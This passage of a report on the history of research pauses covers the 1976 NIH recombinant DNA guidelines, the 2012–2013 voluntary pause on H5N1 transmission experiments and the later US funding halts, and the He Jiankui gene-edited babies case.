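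| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness researchers had confirmed by tests in animals |

Every experiment with *E. coli* needed a level on both scales, so that one barrier could make up for a failure of the other. A secure laboratory made a spill less likely, and if a spill did release a billion EK2 bacteria, the standard would allow the foreign DNA to survive in about ten of them.

Suppose a researcher wanted to copy one chicken gene in *E. coli*. The usual method was a "shotgun" experiment, in which the researcher cut up all the chicken's DNA, put the fragments into bacteria and looked for the bacteria carrying the right one. This required P3 and EK2 because nobody knew what else was in the mixture. A researcher who first purified the desired fragment to at least 99 per cent, and showed that it contained no harmful genes, could drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or to P3 with EK1.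 Once a shotgun experiment had produced a clone, a colony of bacteria all carrying the same fragment, work on it could continue at P2 and EK1 if the researcher characterised it thoroughly and had enough evidence that it was harmless.

Shotgun experiments with primate DNA, including human DNA, were much harder to do because the guidelines required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. No EK3 system existed by January 1977, and few institutions had a P4 laboratory.

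The guidelines kept restrictions on both types of experiment that the 1974 letter had put on hold. Researchers could put DNA from animal viruses into *E. coli*, but only at containment levels P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The experiment that Mertz gave up in 1971 would have fallen into this class. The guidelines still barred work with the more dangerous cancer viruses. They also barred experiments that gave microbes resistance to a drug if the microbes were not known to acquire it naturally and it could make the drug less useful against disease.

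They barred several other things too:

- using DNA from dangerous pathogens, such as the Lassa virus
- copying genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
- releasing recombinant organisms into the environment
- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the advisory committee granted an exception

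For much of the field, the rules were stricter than the pause. The signatories of the 1974 letter had asked scientists only to weigh experiments with animal DNA carefully, so the chicken experiment was allowed throughout the pause. After 1976, an NIH grantee needed a P3 laboratory and a certified EK2 system to do that experiment. By January 1977, the NIH had certified only three EK2 systems, which may explain why Watson had to wait about two years.

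### How funding made the rules binding

The NIH's advisory committee took sixteen months to turn the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines, and debated three versions. Fredrickson also consulted a second committee, which included experts in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and held a public hearing in February 1976. When it announced the guidelines on 23 June, the NIH (1976) acknowledged that they set stricter conditions for research than the Asilomar statement had. The guidelines took effect that day, 23 months after the call for a pause, and appeared in the *Federal Register* on 7 July.

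The NIH enforced the rules through its ordinary grant application process, not by law. Applicants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments, state what containment they would use and certify that they had the facilities and training. Their institution had to set up a biohazard committee, which could inspect the equipment. The NIH's scientific reviewers then checked the applicant's judgement of the risk and could refer disagreements to the advisory committee. Researchers therefore had to satisfy the rules before receiving any money, and the NIH did not have to catch people breaking them afterwards.

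At first the NIH guidelines covered only work that the NIH funded. A committee of federal agencies later got its members to require compliance from the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had all said that the guidelines would apply to their grantees.

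Companies that received no federal money were free to ignore the rules, but Grace reports that they followed them voluntarily. Their motives have to be inferred, but Dworkin's warning about liability applied to companies at least as much as to universities. A company that injured someone after ignoring recognised precautions would have had a weak defence in court. Members of Congress were also drafting bills to regulate laboratories, and open defiance by industry would have strengthened the case for those bills. Fredrickson planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment, which gave company scientists who wanted to publish another reason to comply. Singer expected extensive voluntary compliance from the private sector, but wrote that efforts to extend the requirements to privately funded research were under way.

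The NIH had authority over foreign laboratories only through the grants it gave to some of them. It sent the guidelines to science attachés in Washington, and the head of its recombinant DNA office left for Geneva on the day of the announcement to brief the World Health Organization and other bodies. Britain wrote its own guidelines in 1976. They were somewhat stricter than the American ones for the three lower levels of laboratory and apparently less strict for the highest, and they did not specifically prohibit any experiment. Agencies in other countries also adopted versions of the Asilomar recommendations. The pause began with a single request to scientists everywhere, but national bodies replaced it with rules that differed in detail.

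### Relaxing the rules

The NIH had promised to review the guidelines at least once a year. In 1977 scientists at a conference in Falmouth rejected the idea that *E. coli* K-12 posed a serious risk of becoming a dangerous gut pathogen. But the NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar.

The delay was partly due to the public dispute that followed Asilomar. Cities and towns held hearings, opponents asked courts to forbid the experiments, and members of Congress introduced bills. Loosening the rules then would have looked like proof that scientists could not be trusted to restrain themselves. The NIH broadened the membership of its advisory committee in 1979, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Grace found that few constraints were left by 2015.

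### What the pause achieved

None of the feared hazards appeared, which could mean either that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. After the NIH relaxed its rules, many more laboratories used the techniques under lighter precautions and the feared epidemics still did not occur, which suggests that the stricter precautions were unnecessary. Scientists also learned that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, so the new combinations were less unnatural than they had seemed. The pause therefore shows that scientists could stop their work, but it doesn't show that stopping prevented any harm.

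Fredrickson argues that we should judge the Asilomar conference by what people knew in 1975, without counting the later benefits or the absence of disasters. By that standard, a seven-month delay was a reasonable response to a risk nobody could measure. But some relevant knowledge was already available. Anderson and a British colleague presented evidence at the conference that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid group's report included similar calculations. The debate moved too fast for participants to absorb this evidence. With more time and more infectious disease specialists, they might have adopted milder rules from the start.

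The episode did improve laboratory safety. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and some transferred cultures by sucking them into a pipette through a cotton plug. Berg and the geneticist George Church have both said that encouraging physical precautions was one of Asilomar's most important results. Better precautions would have been worthwhile even if recombinant DNA had posed no special danger.

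### The objection that scientists decided for everyone

Critics have long complained that a small group with a stake in the research made a decision that affected the public. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace this criticism through several authors, including Krimsky in his 1982 history. They object to limiting who is consulted and what questions are asked, because this lets a technology's developers define what the public may debate. They mainly criticize a set of AI principles written at a later meeting at Asilomar, but the argument applies directly to the original conference.

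Dworkin's account supports it. Scientists outnumbered the policy experts by about thirty-five to one, and the lawyers did not help draft the statement. Nobody suggested not doing the research at all. Dworkin thought the agreement was partly an illusion because the strongest opponents had stayed away. He also argued that scientists who regulate themselves can never disprove a charge of self-interest, even when they behave well. The charge would have been even harder to answer if participants had known about Stanford's patent application.

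The organisers argued that the narrow scope made agreement possible. According to Blue and Hogan, Berg credited Asilomar's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Baltimore had told the opening session that if the participants could not reach a consensus, there was no one else to turn to. Dworkin, though critical, credited the organisers with halting their own work, alerting the public and letting journalists watch.

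Berg's argument convincingly explains how 134 people, not counting journalists, reached agreement in four days, but it doesn't show that they were entitled to decide for everyone else. The organisers could reasonably settle what kind of laboratory an experiment needed, but whether society wanted the research and who should profit from it were not questions of biology. Berg himself had doubts about how things had turned out. In a 1977 television interview that Distillations quotes, he said of speaking out, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do", but added that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

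Many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar in 2000 for a meeting on the legacy of the 1975 conference. Blue and Hogan report that those present considered its model no longer appropriate. Opinions on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

The fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference brought harsher judgements. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation may have won scientists public acquiescence and autonomy in the short run but eventually created distrust. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises an editorial in which Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the concerns of people around the world seriously. It is difficult to separate one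 meeting's influence over half a century from everything else that reduced trust in experts. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) is more favourable, and treats the scientists' discussion of their responsibility as a way of publicly accepting it.

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Campos distinguishes three views of the 1975 conference: a model of self-government, a needless disruption of research and an elitist exercise in exclusion. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public that he found it hard to imagine a repeat of 1975, because so few people were doing the work then.

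## How the 2012 pause on bird flu experiments was extended and lifted

In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause modelled partly on the one in 1974. Their field was also small, but this time the people announcing the pause ran the laboratories that had done the worrying experiments. This time they also set an end date, though the pause lasted ten months beyond it.

### The ferret experiments

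H5N1 occasionally infects people, probably through direct contact with sick birds. The Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* reported 610 confirmed human cases since 2003, 59 per cent of them fatal. The virus rarely passed between people, but scientists feared that a few genetic changes could make it spread more easily and start a pandemic.

In 2011 two groups with US government funding found that H5N1 could adapt in this way in ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a strain that spread between ferrets through coughs and sneezes. These strains might not spread among people. But if they could, a laboratory accident might cause the pandemic that the research was meant to help prevent, and anyone able to repeat the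 experiments from a published description might cause one deliberately.

Fouchier described his result at an influenza conference in Malta in September 2011, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers that autumn. In December its members voted unanimously against publishing either in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that they were mainly worried about deliberate misuse, and less about accidents in laboratories trying to repeat the work.

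On 20 December the government asked the two journals to publish the main conclusions without the details needed to replicate the studies, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported. Neither the board nor the government ordered them to comply. The editors were willing to do so if someone found a way to get the details to scientists who needed them.

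The researchers in 1973 voted on their own initiative to record their concern, whereas the pause on bird flu experiments followed pressure from a government advisory board in 2011. The flu researchers announced their pause a month after the government's request.

### What the 39 researchers promised

The announcement appeared in *Science* and *Nature* on 20 January 2012. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, quotes its main terms. For sixty days, the signatories would not do any research leading to highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses that were more transmissible in mammals, or any experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets.

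Berg and his colleagues had mostly asked other people not to start certain experiments. The influenza researchers promised to stop work that some of them were already doing, and the second part of their promise kept Fouchier and Kawaoka from working with viruses they had already made. But the signatories spoke only for themselves and did not ask other laboratories to join them, so a capable researcher who had not signed was free to carry on.

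*Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), which announced the pause, has 39 authors in the University of Hong Kong's record. All 39 signed the letter ending the pause a year later, as did Oleg Kiselev, bringing the total to 40. Several news reports incorrectly gave 40 for both letters, and Fouchier made the same mistake when he told NPR that all 40 people who announced the pause had signed to end it.

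More than half the original signatories worked in the United States. The rest were in the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan and China, including Hong Kong, and Kiselev worked in Russia. The pause was international from its first day, although it depended heavily on scientists in the United States.

Three of the signatories initiated the letter: Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre of Mount Sinai in New York. Paul Keim, who chaired the biosecurity board, had also promoted the idea. Fouchier admitted that they were concerned the government might move to stop such research, and added, "It's a pity that it has come to this." Fear of regulation is much better documented as a motive for this pause than for the 1974 pause, where the evidence for it comes mostly from later in the episode.

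The signatories' main funder also supported the pause. On the day it was announced, Francis Collins, head of the NIH, and Anthony Fauci, head of its infectious disease institute, said that the NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and other US agencies that did or funded such research would abide by it. The NIH had sponsored both ferret studies. No rule made breaking the pause an offence, but a signatory who did so would have been defying the people who paid for the work.

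Fauci said the pause was short because researchers were worried about an open-ended moratorium. He thought sixty days was reasonable "as a start". Michael Osterholm, who sat on the biosecurity board and directed the Minnesota centre, welcomed the pause but thought it overambitious to expect an international plan in sixty days.

### How sixty days became a year

The sixty days ran out on 20 March 2012. By then, according to Nature's *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw*, experts at a meeting on how to proceed safely had agreed that the moratorium would end only once funders and regulators had worked out the biosafety and biosecurity conditions for the research. The meeting also led to a public relations campaign to influence opinion about the research and its potential benefits.

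The pause would now end when safety rules were in place rather than on a fixed date, and the researchers had little control over when that would happen. Waiting for the rules made more sense than resuming on an arbitrary day in March, but the officials writing them had no deadline. The signatories were left with something close to the open-ended moratorium they had wanted to avoid.

Meanwhile the dispute over publication ended in the researchers' favour. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a conference on the risks and benefits of publishing the two studies. In March the biosecurity board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

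The details that had alarmed the board in December became available to every virologist in the world halfway through the pause. The signatories had promised only to stop experiments and had said nothing about delaying publication. Their pause temporarily reduced the risk of an accident in their own laboratories, but not the risk that someone else would misuse the results. Osterholm thought the research should continue, but when the pause ended he said, "The concerns I had 6 months ago I still have today." He thought scientists had not tried hard enough to find a way to share the details only with those who needed them.

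According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the United States also had no general policy for research that might create a pandemic virus. Shortly after the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy for federally funded work with any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. Officials would review experiments likely to have certain effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and could refuse to fund them. The policy would have covered the ferret studies, but it set no higher standard for research that could start a pandemic than for research with much smaller possible consequences.

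Almost eight months after the pause's original term expired, three of the leading researchers called for the work to resume. In December 2012 the NIH held a workshop on a draft framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund, and influenza scientists from several countries attended.

### Who decided that the pause was over

On 23 January 2013, after 369 days, the signatories announced in both journals that the pause was over. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They had wanted time to explain the benefits of the research, describe the safety measures and let governments review their policies. They cited publications and meetings on the benefits and safety measures, WHO recommendations on laboratory safety, and reviews by authorities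 in several countries.

The signatories had adopted the pause themselves, so they could also end it, and they decided without any outside body that they had met the condition for doing so. They said scientists needed approval from their governments and institutions to restart, and should not do so in any country that had yet to decide on conditions for the research. They noted that this advice still applied to the United States and to US-funded work elsewhere.

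They were less certain about which countries were ready. At a press briefing that day, Fouchier, Kawaoka and Richard Webby, another signatory, listed the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the rest of the European Union as ready, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Canada would allow the work only at biosafety level 4, the highest grade of containment, though the signatories considered an enhanced level 3 sufficient. Japan was still reviewing its policy.

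The pause ended at different times for different countries and funders, so Fouchier could restart only part of his laboratory's work. He expected to resume the Dutch-funded part within weeks, but the NIH-funded part had to wait. Kawaoka depended on US funds and could not restart at all. This arrangement respected each government's authority, but it was an odd way to manage pandemic risk, since a virus that escaped from a laboratory in one country could spread to others.

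The signatories also chose to go ahead without the largest funder of influenza research. Fouchier said the group had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long its decision would take. Fauci told CIDRAP the same day that he expected the funding guidance within several weeks, and the US health department issued it on 21 February, 29 days after the pause ended. Waiting for it would have extended the pause by about a month and given the signatories a much stronger claim to have met their own condition. But officials had missed hoped-for dates before, and Fauci could not give an exact timetable.

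### Should the researchers have decided?

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He said that nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits, in the United States or anywhere else. He complained that the organisers of the WHO and NIH meetings had handpicked the panels and filled them with scientists and funders who had a stake in the work, and that both bodies had promised a broader discussion like Asilomar but had not delivered it. An editorial in *Nature*, published alongside the letter, credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions. But it agreed that there was still no independent analysis of the risks and benefits, and suggested that a body such as the WHO might convene one.

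Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told NPR that the moratorium should continue (WGBH, 2013). He asked whether people should start to worry if ten new laboratories were doing this work in two years, or a hundred in five. The signatories had assured the public about their own laboratories, which even Osterholm considered among the best in the world. They said much less about what would happen when less careful laboratories took up the same experiments.

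The researchers replied that delay was also dangerous. H5N1 was still evolving in birds, and Kawaoka argued that it needed only a few changes to spread between mammals. "Not doing the research is really putting us in danger," he said. If scientists knew which changes to look for, they could warn governments to cull infected flocks, and could test vaccines and drugs in advance. Fouchier added that 40 of the world's leading flu experts seemed to think the benefits outweighed the risks.

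Fouchier's point about the 40 experts is weak, since many of them made their living from influenza research and had joined the pause partly to defend that research. Kawaoka's point is better, because a pause does harm if the paused work would have helped to prevent a natural pandemic, and critics who wanted to prolong it needed to take that into account. That possible harm is a reason to decide promptly, but it doesn't follow that the paused researchers should make the decision. Kawaoka's argument also assumes that the experiments would be useful for surveillance and vaccines, which Inglesby doubted.

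The critics also had a practical problem, because nobody had commissioned the independent analysis they wanted. The US government received one from the contractor Gryphon Scientific in April 2016. Waiting for it would have extended the sixty-day pause to more than four years, which the researchers seem very unlikely to have accepted in January 2012. It would have been better to name an independent reviewer at the outset and set a deadline for its report, so that neither the researchers nor a slow government controlled the end date.

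### Did the signatories keep their promise?

There is no well-established case of a signatory breaking the pause. But as in 1974, nobody had the job of looking for one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the work did stop. In January 2013 Fouchier said his laboratory would need some time, though not months, to prepare to restart. Kawaoka publicly complained about having to wait for US rules. The NIH funded both groups and had promised to observe the pause, so either group would have taken a risk by continuing the paused work in secret. Few laboratories could do these experiments, and many of the people who ran those laboratories had signed on to the pause.

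The hardest case to judge is a study by Hualan Chen of the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China, who signed both letters. In May 2013, a little over three months after the pause ended, Chen's group published a paper in *Science* on hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus, some of which spread between guinea pigs. Guinea pigs are mammals, so creating such viruses looks like the kind of work the signatories had promised to suspend.

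The publication date does not show that Chen broke the promise. The pause never covered publication, and Fouchier and Kawaoka had both published papers during it. But three months is very little time for a large study and peer review, so the group almost certainly did most of the work before 23 January 2013. Chen complied fully if the group had finished by 20 January 2012, but broke the pause if it created or tested the hybrids during the following year. Laboratory records could settle the question, but the signatories had never agreed to show theirs to anyone. Without those records, there is not enough evidence to call the study a breach or to cite the pause as an example of perfect compliance.

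### How the US government took over

Since 2013 the US government, rather than researchers, has decided when this kind of work stops and restarts. It has halted funding twice, each time for longer than the voluntary pause.

| Halt | Who imposed it | Work covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | 39 researchers | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | 20 January 2012 to 23 January 2013 |
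| Funding pause | US government | Selected gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | 17 October 2014 to December 2017 (for the health department) |
| Suspension under an executive order | US president | Federally funded research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" | Since May 2025 |

In February 2013, thirteen months after the call for a pause, the health department issued a framework that was the first set of rules specifically for experiments like the ferret studies. The department would fund such work only if it met seven criteria. Among other things, the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, the question had to matter greatly to public health, and there could be no safer way to answer it. Officials above the funding agency also had to approve each project. This partly answered the complaint about conflicts of interest, although the reviewers still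 worked for the department that funded the research.

The argument continued despite the framework. In 2014 the CDC and the NIH reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved making viruses more dangerous, but if the country's leading laboratories could make such mistakes, others could too. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks were properly assessed. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and could be done safely. Fouchier and Kawaoka had led the 2012 pause, so with them on that side, another pause led by researchers was unlikely.

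The government froze new funding that October. The freeze was to last until the government adopted a new policy after broad deliberation, which took years. The National Academies held two international symposia, Gryphon delivered its analysis, and the biosecurity board made its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, but each department had to set up its own review before it could resume funding. The health department did so that December, 38 months after the freeze began. No other department followed, so the freeze technically remained in force for them.

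*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* counts only four projects that went through the new review in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth, which it considered in 2024. The small number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the policy's term for the viruses it covered. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or a lot of research was escaping review.

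A dispute over the Wuhan Institute of Virology showed how much the scope of research restrictions depended on definitions. The NIH had funded work there that combined parts of bat coronaviruses, and had decided that neither the freeze nor the later review applied to it. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, by which he meant any research that made a virus more harmful. Fauci disagreed, using the term only for research that required the special review. The influenza researchers had avoided this kind of argument in 2012 by limiting their pause to one virus and one outcome, but this left out every other virus that might start a pandemic.

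### The 2025 order and the 2026 funding ban

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, telling agencies to stop funding what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the NIH was to end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the others until a new policy was in place. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

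The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research with any biological agent if the work seeks or risks one of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one. The ferret experiments of 2011 would very probably be ineligible for funding. Researchers whose work might meet this definition must either convince a new independent review body that it doesn't or change their plans so that it doesn't. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

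For research that meets the definition, the suspension is turning into a ban. Other suspended projects may resume only once agencies have published guidance and the government has set up the review body, as NIH explained in its notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The review body was due by 18 October and NIH's guidance by 17 November. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. The suspension had by then lasted about eighteen months.

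Scientists have criticised the policy as both vague and severe. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said it could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to the article on 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, warned that it would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In 2013, by contrast, critics thought that researchers had ended a narrow pause too easily.

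According to its policy document, the government still cannot end all such research by American organisations without new legislation. For now, universities that take federal life sciences money must report privately funded work of this kind every year. Institutions with no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later if they refuse. The government also encourages other countries to stop the research, whoever pays for it, but it has little power over work it does not fund.

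## Why scientific consensus did not stop gene-edited babies, and how fast the reaction came

In 2017, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, started recruiting couples for an embryo-editing trial. Leading scientists had agreed in public that it was too early to make gene-edited babies, but nobody was responsible for checking whether someone was making them anyway. Nor had anyone in heritable genome editing made a promise like the influenza researchers' 2012 promise to stop their work.

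### What scientists had agreed

In 2012 biologists turned CRISPR, an immune system found in bacteria, into a tool for editing DNA. According to *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, it was much cheaper and more accurate than earlier methods. In March 2015 prominent scientists wrote in *Science* that they would "strongly discourage" anyone from editing the human germline for clinical use, even in countries that might permit it, while scientists and governments discussed the implications. In April a research group reported that it had used CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

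In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organising committee's closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), encouraged laboratory research, including on early embryos, provided that nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. It said clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Even then, clinical use should proceed only under regulatory oversight. The committee judged that no proposed use met these criteria, and recommended revisiting the question regularly.

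The committee had defined an activity and stated conditions for allowing it, so the result looked much like a moratorium, and the Stanford law professor Henry Greely thinks it was one in effect. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019), he points out that scientists kept saying that no one should edit the germline until certain conditions were met, and that those conditions had not been met. But the committee asked nobody to commit to anything. It set no minimum period, gave nobody the job of deciding when the conditions had been met, and arranged no monitoring or penalties. PBS's *Gene editing designer babies would be 'irresponsible,' says international scientific committee* (2015) reported that the committee had stopped short of calling for a full ban on the research.

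Later documents made the conditions look more like instructions. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" if they met strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published a similar report in July 2018. No one was appointed to apply the criteria, so a researcher could assess his own project, as He Jiankui did. In November 2018 Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had helped write the 2017 report, asked him whether he understood the principles in the two documents. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he replied.

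The 2017 report doesn't support that claim. It treated broad public participation as a critical condition for approving trials, and he had kept his trial secret. Richard Hynes, who also helped write the report, said it strained the facts to suggest that it had given him any licence. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut disagreed, arguing that scientific leaders had contributed to what happened by failing to set a clear enough limit. Both can be partly right. A careful reader of the report would have stopped, but a simple request not to start any pregnancy before a fixed date would have left much less to interpret.

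### The trial

*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reconstructed the trial from interviews, messages and video. In early 2017, He Jiankui told a small meeting in California that it would be extremely irresponsible to create gene-edited people before solving CRISPR's safety problems. Five weeks later, on 7 March, he applied to a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee for permission to create gene-edited babies.

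He planned to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein on the surface of immune cells that HIV uses to infect them. The husbands in the trial had HIV, but doctors could already prevent them from passing it to their children by washing their sperm. The edit was supposed to protect the children from catching HIV later in life. The first two couples came to discuss consent on 10 June 2017, and six more joined the trial later. An early attempt to establish a pregnancy failed, but by April 2018 one woman was pregnant with edited embryos. She gave birth to twin girls that October.

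He Jiankui planned to announce the births a month or two after the second international summit on genome editing, due to open in Hong Kong on 27 November. He had arranged to publish a scientific paper at the same time as an exclusive story by the Associated Press. But he had also posted descriptions of the trial in an official Chinese registry, where a reporter for MIT Technology Review found them. The magazine's story appeared early on 26 November in China, when it was still 25 November in the United States, so sources give both dates. The Associated Press then reported that the twins had been born, and He Jiankui released five unfinished videos defending the experiment.

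On 28 November he spoke at the summit for twenty minutes and answered questions for another forty, while more than a million people watched online. His slides indicated that only one twin had the edit in both copies of the gene, so her sister would have no protection from HIV. He also revealed that a second woman was pregnant. Baltimore, who chaired the summit and had helped organise Asilomar 43 years earlier, told the audience that scientists had failed to regulate themselves "because of a lack of transparency".

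### The people who already knew

The trial was less secret than it first appeared. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist whom He Jiankui had hired, counted about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. They included scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician.

Many of the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's project had objected to it. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who had helped write the 2017 report, spent over half an hour in January 2018 telling He Jiankui why the project was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, warned him that he was putting a child's health at risk. When Mello learned of the pregnancy, he replied that he was glad for him but would "rather not be kept in the loop on this". Stephen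 Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, said he had discouraged the project and then urged him to follow proper ethical procedures. When told of the pregnancy, Quake wrote back, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Stanford later cleared Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist William Hurlbut, who had also tried to dissuade He Jiankui, but released no details of its review.

The most disputed role is Michael Deem's. Deem supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice University and attended the consent meeting in June 2017. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams cites a 2022 STAT report that Deem had regularly received data from the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

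Greely found that none of the academics known to have had hints or direct knowledge of the work had told anyone before the news broke. He thinks they should have, but explains why scientists rarely report each other:

- People learn from childhood to despise informers, even when informing is the right thing to do.
- Scientists rely on confidentiality to discuss unpublished work without a rival getting there first.
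- A scientist who reports a colleague will almost certainly ruin that relationship, and other colleagues may shun the informer too.
- The accused may sue for libel or slander, and an informer who is also a competitor is especially exposed.

Porteus gave a simpler reason. He had thought about telling someone but didn't know where to go. A scientist can take a concern about someone at the same university to a dean or an ombudsman, but a professor in California had no obvious way to report a scientist in Shenzhen.

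Private objections persuaded Berg to suspend his SV40 experiment in 1971. Porteus and Hurlbut also tried to dissuade He Jiankui privately, but they failed because he had already made up his mind. Private persuasion is easy for the objector, which is probably why so many people chose it, but it works only on someone who is open to persuasion. At least seven months passed between the emails about the pregnancy and the first news story.

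Greely suggested requiring scientists to report some kinds of illegal, unethical or dangerous research to a designated body. Those who reported in good faith would be immune from lawsuits. The presidents of three national academies also called for an international mechanism for raising concerns. Greely admitted that such a body would have to sift through complaints from jealous rivals and disgruntled co-workers, and wondered who would want the job. Any agreement between competitors, including one between AI companies, would need to solve Porteus's problem of whom to tell.

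### From condemnation to prison

| Event | Date | Days after the news broke in China |
|---|---|---|
| News of the trial and births | 26 November 2018 | 0 |
| Summit organisers' statement | 28 November 2018 | 2 |
| University has dismissed He Jiankui | By 28 January 2019 | 63 at most |
| Call for a moratorium | 13 March 2019 | 107 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) expert committee meets | 18 March 2019 | 112 |
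| News of his prison sentence | 30 December 2019 | 399 |

Scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. Before He Jiankui gave his talk, more than 100 Chinese scientists had signed a declaration calling the research "crazy". His university said it had known nothing about the project, and the hospital said the signatures on his ethics approval appeared to have been forged. *Are scientists' reactions to 'CRISPR babies' about ethics or self-governance?* (Frahm and Doezema, 2019) mentions that he had been dismissed by late January, so the date of his dismissal is approximate.

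Penalties took longer, and most of the serious ones came from the Chinese state. The state news agency Xinhua reported that investigators in Guangdong province had concluded that He Jiankui defied government bans in pursuit of "personal fame and gain". The investigators published no evidence and included no outsiders. In December 2019 China sentenced him to three years in prison. Wired's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025) gives the charge as "illegal medical practices".

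It is not entirely clear which rule he was breaking when he started. *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* states that Chinese guidelines already prohibited germline editing for clinical use. Cohen writes more cautiously that regulations in many countries, including China, "arguably" prohibited it, and that some were vaguely worded. The charge fits Cohen's account, because prosecutors used an offence of unlawful medical practice, not one written for embryo editing.

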